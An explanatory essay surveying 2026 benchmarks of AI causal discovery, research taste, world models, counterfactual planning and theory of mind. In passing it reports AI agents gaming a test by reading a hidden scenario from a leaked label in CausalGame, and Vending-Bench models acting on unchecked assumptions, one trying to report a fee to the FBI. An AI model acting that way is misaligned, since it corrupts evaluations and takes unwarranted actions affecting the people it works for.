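The simplest blicket tasks are no longer difficult for machines. In the five-object version in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), every agent found the easier rule on every run. Some researchers now look at how models test their guesses as well as whether their final guess is right. For example, *Failing to Falsify* (2026) counts how often a model tries a combination that conflicts with its current guess. A learner that only tries combinations it expects to work can keep a wrong rule for a long time.

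### Where investigations go wrong

The leading models still perform differently from one another in larger simulated worlds. Liu and colleagues ran 3,802 episodes with 13 models, which had to spend a limited budget on observations and experiments. They traced 94.5% of the errors to how the models collected evidence and the rest to how they interpreted it. Many models never tested some of the candidate causes, or tested them without holding the others fixed. With 125 times the budget, one agent's share of exactly right answers rose from 17% to 78%, but it still ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of episodes.

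A simple statistical recipe found the right causes in 299 of 300 trials with the normal budget, so the budget was not the obstacle. The recipe screens the variables, runs one controlled comparison for each candidate and applies a standard significance test. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and got every answer right. Three other models had never run one. They started to when the prompt contained a five-step procedure, but got only 87%, 73% and 40% of answers right. Final answers can also make a model look better than it is. On one set of problems, the two weakest models gathered enough evidence to confirm or rule out only 2% and 5% of the possible causes, yet they gave exactly the right answer 13% and 33% of the time.

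*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) sets a harder task. A greenhouse, hospital ward or other system has started to perform badly, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a repair. It can adjust about 25 controls. Some act on the cause, some only relieve the symptoms, some do harm and the rest do nothing. The names are realistic, but the researchers assign the causal roles at random, so the agent can't rely on common sense about greenhouses. An agent passes if its repair achieves at least 90% of the possible improvement and its account of the causes is broadly correct.

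GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of these worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never passed, although it was among the best at answering causal questions that Chen and colleagues had already formulated. GPT-6 Astra was among the weaker models on those questions, but that task allowed only four turns and gave no credit for badly formatted answers, so the result may understate its ability. Still, the change in rankings is good evidence that answering causal questions and deciding what to investigate are different skills.

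Astra succeeded in 53% of worlds, counting only whether the repair worked. A script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome, then tested the most promising ones, repaired nearly as many. Neither could repair worlds with two independent causes. The agents struggled partly because of limited memory, since they normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Astra could see the full conversation history, its pass rate rose to 56%, from 41% in its first run.

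A classical method also came out ahead in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026). It scored 43% on a measure that penalises both missing and false causal arrows, compared with 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 23% for GPT-5.4. Arrows drawn at random scored 24%, which suggests that the benchmark needs work before anyone relies on the ranking. Deb and colleagues present the results as a calibration exercise. The models tended to infer too many causal links, and the classical method too few.

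### Hunches and research taste

In these simulated worlds, the examiner decides which variables exist. Real researchers have to choose experiments without a list of options, often on a hunch. Chace doubts that machines have the conviction behind a human hunch, but an examiner can still check whether the machines' chosen experiments produce useful results.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, did this for research on AI itself. They wrote eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, wrote and ran the code. They recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the human baseline. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one high-end processor. A model that took 20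 hours to match the score the expert reached in 40 had a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone hardly changed the result. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123, mostly because of the experts' pay. This is strong evidence against the view that machines cannot choose experiments well, but only for problems with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers of two earlier Claude models fell by roughly half. In almost every one of these runs, the models built their own measures of progress, which Chace counts as a mark of good scientists.

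The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest ones first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested hunches directly by asking models to predict an experiment's score before it ran. The simplest baseline is to predict that the score will not change. Because training involves randomness, even a perfect forecaster would make some errors. The best models closed about half the gap between that baseline's error and the unavoidable error.

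Models do worse when the standard is the opinion of experienced researchers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Researchers can also be wrong about which proposal would be more fruitful, whereas TasteVal scores models against what actually happened.

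### New ideas and combinations of old ones

Opus 5.5 might have won by combining known methods efficiently. To measure originality, Jaffe and Sherburn had another model search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions. A submission was "Tuned" if it adjusted a standard recipe, "Composed" if it combined published components in a new way, "Modified" if it changed the structure of at least one component, and "Invented" only if it contained a component found nowhere in the literature. None of the 540 was classified as "Invented", and neither were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs.

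None of the human submissions qualified either, so this result is not clear support for Chace. The experts' work was 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. Forty hours of computing on a practical problem seldom produces a new concept, whether people or AI systems do the work.

The same data are relevant to analogy, such as applying a lesson from mechanics to finance, which Chace thinks machines do badly. Composing published methods requires some understanding of how they fit together, and Composed submissions were the most common kind once a multiplier reached 0.5. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no borrowing between distant fields, even in the strongest submissions. They think progress may slow if further gains come to depend on such borrowing.

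A modest form of variable invention is to suspect a cause that is missing from the data. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a game about designing drones. The agent decides which parts to reinforce, but it sees damage only on the drones that return. In one set of scenarios, a working antenna gives away the drone's position, so many of the surviving drones have broken antennas. Reinforcing the antenna looks sensible but increases losses. In another set, interference that the agent cannot observe affects both how high drones fly and how many are lost, so altitude looks like the cause of the losses.

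Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 30 models, kept 68% of its drones, while the best possible designs would have kept 78% to 85%. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in the written report, so most of the good designs probably came from trial and error. Some agents took a shortcut by reading the hidden scenario from a label the software leaked. Opus 4.5 is about a year behind the leading models of December 2026, and newer models may do better.

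### Orbits without gravity

Physics offers a more ambitious example. Newton explained the movements of the planets with a variable that nobody could see, the force of gravity, which depends on two masses and the distance between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a neural network on the simulated orbits of planets in many solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position very accurately. When they trained it a little further to predict the force acting on each planet, it did badly, and the formula that best described its answers looked nothing like Newton's. They also got different formulas for different samples of solar systems. The network had apparently learned many local shortcuts instead of one law.

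The result shows that accurate prediction does not require the right concepts. Astronomers, too, predicted eclipses for many centuries without a theory of gravity. Training rewarded the network only for predicting the next position, not for finding a force, and the network could not run experiments or compare its shortcuts. The study is therefore better evidence about learning by prediction alone than about research agents that can do both.

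*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), makes the general argument, which it calls the Abstraction Barrier. Today's models learn mainly from human writing, in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and causality. A model can absorb and recombine these concepts, but it may have no way to form new ones from raw observations. To Genewein and colleagues, it seems highly improbable that a modern model trained on as much text as today's, but with only pre-Newtonian science in it, could reason its way to general relativity.

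The thought experiment is less decisive than it sounds, because no single person in 1650 could have reasoned their way to general relativity either. People needed more than two centuries, new instruments and many failed theories to get there. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step, from Kepler's laws and Galileo's experiments to Newton's laws, if it could make its own observations. The report does not include such a test.

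Genewein and colleagues present the barrier as a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. In his version, computation needs an experiencing agent to connect symbols with physical reality. Someone could reject that and still accept that new concepts require contact with the world. A machine with sensors and a laboratory might then invent concepts, but only as fast as chemical reactions and living organisms allow. The report adds that large groups of AI systems might become superintelligent even if each member stayed within human concepts.

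### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous problems in mathematics, a field that needs no laboratory. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had checked the proof.

In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions involving three variables each. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but under the hypothesis it must always grow in proportion to n. OpenAI's AI disproved this with a proof that the proof checker Lean could verify. Anthropic posted its own refutation, in which an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm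 with no human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, also with Lean versions. The determinant and the permanent are both calculated from a square table of numbers, using formulas that differ only in their plus and minus signs. The determinant can be calculated quickly, but the proofs show that no method can calculate the permanent using a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. Mathematicians had been trying to settle this since the late 1970s, and Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

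Chace claimed that machines merely optimise within the frame they are given. If that means they cannot overturn what experts believe, these results largely refute it. Many results in computer science had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But Chace also wrote that machines seldom propose such tests "unprompted", and here people had already identified the problems. All three were famous, so no machine had to notice that they were worth asking about. The results also fit *From AGI to ASI*, which attributes AI's recent successes to mastery of questions that people have defined and whose answers they can verify.

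The proofs probably differ in whether they contain new concepts. A single counterexample can disprove a conjecture, and existing terms may be enough to describe it. Finding one is a form of search, though the search can be very sophisticated. After the Fable model helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another old problem, Terence Tao observed that the counterexample was very quick to check but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. A new algorithm, such as the one for 3-SAT, is a new method for an old problem. VP ≠ VNP is the most promising place to look for a new concept, because no number of examples can prove that every possible method fails, though a proof might still succeed by combining known tools in a new way.

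Mathematicians have credited AI with ideas as well as answers. When Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points, they wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify. But an idea that solves one problem is less widely useful than a variable such as "spin", which physicists use in thousands of problems. Évariste Galois introduced groups around 1830 to study which equations have solutions of a certain form, and scientists later used them to classify crystals. The proofs of autumn 2026 are only weeks old, so no one has had time to find out what else their ideas can be used for.

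## World models and counterfactual planning

Knowing what causes what is useful mainly because it lets people predict what an action will do before they take it. A world model is an internal representation that makes such predictions. From the current state s and a possible action a, it predicts the next state:

predicted next state = f(s, a)

In chess, the state is the position on the board, the action is a move, and f follows from the rules. For a robot in a kitchen, the state might be a camera image. Nobody can write down f for a kitchen, so engineers train a neural network to approximate it. If the outcome of an action is partly random, f gives a probability for each possible next state.

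A planner tries out actions in the model before trying them in the world. It proposes several sequences of actions, applies f repeatedly to predict where each would lead, scores the predicted outcomes, and takes the first action of the best sequence. Then it compares the real result with the prediction, corrects the model if they differ, and plans again.

That correction matters because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state, so errors accumulate. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that every step is right is 90% over ten steps and 37% over a hundred. A planner that checks the real state after each action doesn't carry earlier prediction errors into its next plan.

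### Good directions from a bad map

In 2024, before the network was shown to predict planetary orbits without learning Newton's law, Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap between prediction and understanding using taxi journeys in Manhattan. They trained neural networks on turn-by-turn directions between intersections, without giving them a map. The networks proposed a legal next turn almost every time, and nearly all their routes reached the destination.

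Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the directions fitted any single map. If two routes end at the same intersection, the same turns should be possible afterwards. If they end at different intersections, some sequence of turns should be possible after one route but not the other. The networks often failed these checks. When the researchers reconstructed the street plan that the directions implied, it contained nonexistent streets with impossible orientations, some of which passed over other streets.

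The bad map did no harm on ordinary journeys, because a network can navigate using fragments of familiar routes. But when closing 1% of streets forced detours, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Networks trained on random routes formed better maps than networks trained on sensible ones, probably because they had seen more unusual turns. The training data was therefore partly at fault, not only learning by prediction.

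These small networks learned only directions, so they are poor evidence about the AI systems of late 2026. The study is more useful for showing how to test whether a system has a world model. An examiner should change something, or put the system somewhere it has never been.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), does the second. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and accepts at most five keys, an undo key and a click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers, conventions such as green for "go", and anything resembling an existing game, so the player can rely only on very basic ideas, such as that objects persist and bounce and that some of them pursue goals. The first level is easy, and later levels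 combine what the player learned earlier.

The foundation published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for its competition.

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco for the human baseline, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Ten people tried each candidate game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. Half of all attempts took less than seven and a half minutes. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each game, not that each person could finish every game. OpenAI later estimated from the published logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

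The score depends on how few moves a player needs on first meeting a game. If people need h moves for a level and the AI needs a, then:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the median number of moves among the people who completed the level, so people who got stuck don't affect it. An AI that needs twice as many moves as h scores 25%, and one that needs five times as many scores 4%. Thinking between moves doesn't affect the score. The formula gives extra credit for using fewer moves than h, up to a cap, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

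These rules can rank a player who finishes the game below one who doesn't. A player who completes all five levels in twice as many moves as people take gets 25%, while one who matches people on the first three levels but never gets past the fourth gets 40%.

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Squaring the ratio exaggerates such failures, but the effect is limited because the testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. Any level a model completes therefore earns at least about 4%, so Opus 4.6 had completed at most an eighth of the levels, counted by weight.

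### How the spring models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Their most common failure was noticing what an action did without turning it into a rule they could use to plan. In one game, Opus 4.7 worked out by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth it saw another key pour paint. It never concluded that it should rotate the container and then pour to reproduce the picture in the corner.

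Both models also mistook the games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves following those games' rules. Success could also mislead them. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 moves on the false assumption that a click teleported its character, but the second level required the real rule, and the run never recovered. The Manhattan networks' local knowledge likewise worked only until the situation changed.

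### From 0.5% to 100%

By November, the top score was 100%. Much of the publicity about this rise compared results from two different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Under the Provider Adapter, in use since September, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses long conversations instead of cutting off the beginning.

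| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

All these scores are for the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 100% for GPT-6.2 without naming a harness, but the figures match the Provider Adapter runs. The Standard scores for the three autumn models below GPT-6 Astra come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's year-end results.

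The dispute over harnesses began in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol had done poorly in the official test. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

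The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The scores are not comparable because Opus 5 earned its score on the harder, semi-private games. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones under the official harness.

In his reply to OpenAI, François Chollet, who devised the ARC benchmarks, ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both kinds of result.

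Its original policy had been stricter, for good reason. In early tests, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built while studying a few of the public games. It scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. The researchers' own intelligence therefore accounted for part of the 97.1% score.

The Provider Adapter contains no advice about the games, so that objection does not apply to it. It is also closer to the conditions of the human test, since people remember what they were thinking one move ago. ARC Prize still holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. That is a fair demand of an AGI, but a low Standard score can result from poor note-taking as well as a poor world model, and the adapter makes these causes easier to tell apart.

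ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings of reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning off than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With reasoning off, there is presumably little reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit may come from keeping a fuller record of the game.

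TNW's headline goes too far, though. The Standard scores alone rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in less than eight months, and no adapter can explain that. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports one small change to the Standard test. Around the time Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, the foundation reworded the prompt to invite models to carry useful context forward. The clearer prompt might account for a few points of the roughly 80-point rise, but hardly for the rest.

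### What Astra wrote down

The notes that GPT-6 Astra kept during play are the most direct evidence of a world model. Earlier models also wrote notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and dense. Astra invented a shorthand for each game. The line "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" is a plan for changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms in a particular order. Another note records the turn, the player's coordinates and facing direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. Together, such notes contain a state, a set of actions and the rules that connect them, which f(s, a) requires.

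In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find a path, then added programs for combat and the patrols' movements. It also wrote a program that compared Astra's predictions with what happened, which is the correction step of the planning loop. The human testers couldn't use code, so ARC Prize treats this as a result for the model and its software together.

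Zeng, Wang and colleagues had already built a harness called Schema around the same idea in July (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). It makes a model decide which objects and variables matter, write the game's rules as a program, test the program against everything observed so far, and plan inside it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games this way. The total is somewhat inflated because Fable 5 also played any game on which Opus 4.8 scored below 80, and the better score counted. Still, Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% on the semi-private games without help. The models of early summer could evidently build good world models when a procedure required it, and by September Astra was doing much of this without being told to.

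### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize's researchers had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because they thought even an AI that solved a game would need much more exploration first. They now say that a leading model tends either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person.

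The baseline is a typical successful player, so the result does not show that Astra beats the best human players. The testers also earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for using fewer moves. The models didn't know how they would be scored, so neither the testers nor the models had much reason to limit their moves.

Humans rank ahead of Astra on cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. Chollet's ARC Prize foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On these games, Astra meets that standard in number of moves but not in cost.

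### Practice on similar puzzles

Chace wrote in November 2025 that machines' world models fail outside their training conditions. The semi-private games are supposed to fall outside those conditions, because they are unpublished and the designers made them different from the public games. But developers have known the format since the launch and could have trained models on thousands of invented games of the same type.

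The foundation suspects that something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which consist of coloured-grid puzzles with each colour written as a number. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated the numbers into colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned the benchmark or its colour code.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, level with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, where the score rose from 1.5% to 30.2%. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre.

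Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result on one unusual game could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite trailing far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, though much smaller ones. The Witness results suggest that Opus 5 benefited from both training on the genre and a real improvement in reasoning. Because they concern only Opus 5, they don't show how much of Astra's later success came from practice.

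ARC Prize notes another limitation, which even complete secrecy would not remove. In its games, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and every level has a fixed goal. Real environments involve chance and other people, and the goal is often unclear. There is some evidence from less predictable games. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised daily challenge in the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. However, the original *Slay the Spire* was popular and well documented, so Sol had relevant knowledge to start with.

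### Physical objects

A coloured grid contains no friction or weight, and nothing in it slips. Psychologists test whether babies understand the physics of real objects by showing them an impossible event, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and checking whether they look at it for longer. Researchers adapt the method for video models by comparing two clips, one possible and one impossible, and measuring in which of them the model's predictions go further wrong:

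surprise = distance between what the model predicted and what appeared

In early 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested V-JEPA, a model that learned by predicting an abstract summary of each missing part of a video instead of every pixel. On IntPhys, a set of simple clips that pairs possible events with physically impossible ones, its prediction error was higher for the impossible version 98% of the time. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that could process video, performed close to chance.

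Meta's IntPhys 2, released in June 2025, has more complicated and realistic scenes than the first IntPhys. It tests whether a model recognizes that objects persist, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and do not pass through one another. People got nearly everything right, while most models scored at about chance. V-JEPA's 98% on the first test evidently did not mean that it understood objects in general. All these results are at least eighteen months old, which is a long time given how quickly scores rose on ARC-AGI-3.

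V-JEPA 2, which Meta also released in June 2025, uses what it learned from video to choose actions. After learning from more than a million hours of video, the model trained on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, which included data on the arm's movements, and learned to predict what a movement would change. Researchers then gave it a picture of the desired result. It predicted the outcomes of many possible movements, made the one whose predicted outcome was closest to the picture, looked again, and repeated the process. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects successfully 65% to 80% of the time. It took about 16 seconds to plan each action.

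In November 2026, a general-purpose model did well in a simulated version of such work. On RoboDojo, where a model controls a two-armed robot from camera images, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%, and Fable 5.1, only ten weeks older than Fable 5.2, scored 27.6%. Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically to control robots.

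Anthropic says the improvement extends to tasks on which it never explicitly trained the model. Its announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes the model controlling real robots to solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture. These demonstrations come without a success rate, so the simulated score is better evidence. That score also best fits Chace's word "brittle", since Fable 5.2 still missed about a third of the available marks. GPT-6 Astra built nearly perfect models of abstract games but scored less than half as much as Fable 5.2 with a robot, so skill in one kind of world does not automatically carry over to another.

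Robots are more reliable in familiar surroundings. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If each part has a 96% chance of success and failures are independent, the robot sorts ten parts without a mistake about 66% of the time. A factory can have someone deal with the failures, but the same failure rate would be harder to accept in a home, where it could mean dropping one pan in 25.

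### What would have happened otherwise

An agent plans by predicting what will happen if it acts. Learning from experience often requires it to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently, which is harder. The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes three steps for doing this: infer the background conditions from what actually happened, change the action, and predict the result under those same conditions.

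Suppose a van driver can take a mountain pass or the motorway. The pass is open on 80% of days. If she takes it, she earns 10 when it is open and loses 20 when it is closed and she has to turn back. She always earns 5 on the motorway. One day she takes the motorway and finds heavy traffic, which happens on 90% of days when the pass is closed and 20% of days when it is open. Would the pass have been better?

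1. She infers the background. The traffic makes it more likely that the pass was closed:

   P(closed | traffic) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 0.53

2. She changes the action. In her imagination she takes the pass, but leaves it open or closed as it was, because her choice of road doesn't affect that.

3. She predicts the result. On average, the pass would have brought her 0.47 × 10 − 0.53 × 20 ≈ −5.9.

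Before she left home, taking the pass was worth 4 on average. This is the value of the intervention, do(X), across all days. The counterfactual is about this particular day, so evidence from the day changes the answer. A driver who skipped the first step would still value the pass at 4 and conclude that taking the motorway had gained her only 1. Given the traffic, it gained her about 10.9 on average.

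Counterfactual planning applies the same thinking in advance. The driver asks which unknown fact would change her choice, and whether it is worth finding out. Suppose that a phone call to check on the pass costs her 1:

| Plan | Average result |
|---|---|
| Take the pass | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Take the motorway | 5 |
| Call first, then take the pass if it is open and the motorway if not | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 8 |

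Calling is the best plan even though the call itself earns nothing. It would still be worth making if it subtracted less than 4 from the result. If the person on the phone were right only 90% of the time, the average result would be 7.1, and the call would still be worth making.

Chace's complaint is about a driver who never considers that the pass might be closed. The driver values the pass at 10 and takes it every day, but averages 4. Her arithmetic is correct, and calculating more carefully would not help her.

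Tests of counterfactual reasoning have mostly measured how well models do the arithmetic. CLadder (Zhijing Jin and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,000 yes-or-no questions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals, each describing in words which variables affect which. GPT-4 answered 62% correctly, and 70% when the prompt led it through the causal analysis step by step. CounterBench (2025) contains 1,000 questions about counterfactuals only, many with nonsense names, and most models did little better than guessing. These scores are out of date. A model that can write programs can now calculate such answers exactly if it correctly identifies the background conditions that have to stay the same.

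ARC-AGI-3 reveals little about this ability, despite its emphasis on world models. Its games involve no chance, so the player has no luck to infer after the event. In games with an undo key, the player, unlike the driver, can also go back and take the other branch.

### Hidden constraints and long plans

TravelPlanner, a benchmark from 2024, comes closer to Chace's point. A model has to plan a trip of several days within a budget, using databases of flights, hotels and restaurants. The plan must meet the traveller's stated requirements and also follow rules that any sensible planner would follow without being told, such as not sending the traveller to the same restaurant twice. GPT-4's plans met every requirement in 0.6% of cases. It also struggled with the stated requirements, so the figure doesn't measure only missed assumptions. GPT-4 is also far behind the models of late 2026.

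The longer a job takes, the more likely a planner is to run into something it did not foresee. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then finds an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but only 27 minutes at an 80% success rate. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours at a 50% success rate, with a confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks long enough to make the model fail.

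An agent with a time horizon of 14.5 hours has an even chance of finishing a task that would take a person that long. The agent's own working time may be different. The tasks used to measure time horizons have clear instructions and a definite test of success, so they contain fewer hidden constraints than a typical job.

By November 2026, some agents were working for much longer. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days, and the resulting system starts up on a laptop and has its own windows, file storage and network driver. This is strong evidence that an AI system can keep a large plan coherent. But programmers have been writing operating systems for decades, and an agent can quickly and easily test whether its code runs, so it soon discovers most of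 the constraints.

Business gives slower and less reliable feedback. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs introduced in 2025, a model runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it ended with $844. But the model's worst run lost money. Models often went wrong by acting as if a delivery had arrived when it had not. Some then concluded, without checking, that the business had failed, and one tried to report the daily fee to the FBI.

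Later models were steadier. In a harder version that simulates a full year, Opus 4.6 was profitable, averaging about $8,000 in early 2026, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. On AutomationBench, which tests ordinary business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score in November 2026 at 53.9%, while Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%. Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where a player can discover every hidden rule within a few minutes.

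Real businesses are harder still. As of December 2026, AI agents had run 15 of them for 77 hours and lost money on every one, according to the news site Paktechstan. Many human owners would also lose money in their first three days, so a fair test would last for months and give human managers the same 15 businesses.

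## Understanding other people and groups

A business depends on customers who have beliefs about its prices and on suppliers who guess what it can afford. Predicting what they will do takes theory of mind. Chace wrote in Forbes that passing classroom tests of theory of mind is very different from navigating office politics.

### False beliefs

The best-known classroom test is the false-belief task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The question is where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because she didn't see Anne move it.

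A second-order version asks about a belief about a belief. Suppose Sally secretly watches Anne through the window:

| | Sally sees nothing | Sally secretly watches |
|---|---|---|
| Where the marble is | Box | Box |
| Where Sally thinks it is (first order) | Basket | Box |
| Where Anne thinks Sally thinks it is (second order) | Basket | Basket |

In the second case, Sally will go to the box, and Anne will be surprised.

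*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with 250 people on five kinds of test. Follow-up experiments brought the human total to 1,907. The models and nearly all the people passed the false-belief tests, including new stories written for the study. GPT-4 also scored higher than the human sample on recognising irony, taking hints and explaining misdirection.

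GPT-4 did worse than people only on questions about faux pas. In one story, Jill has just bought curtains, and Lisa tells her they are horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't make this clear. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, it answered correctly every time, so its earlier mistakes came from too much caution. LLaMA2 beat people on the original question, but the right answer is always "no", and the model seems simply to have been biased towards saying that the speaker didn't know.

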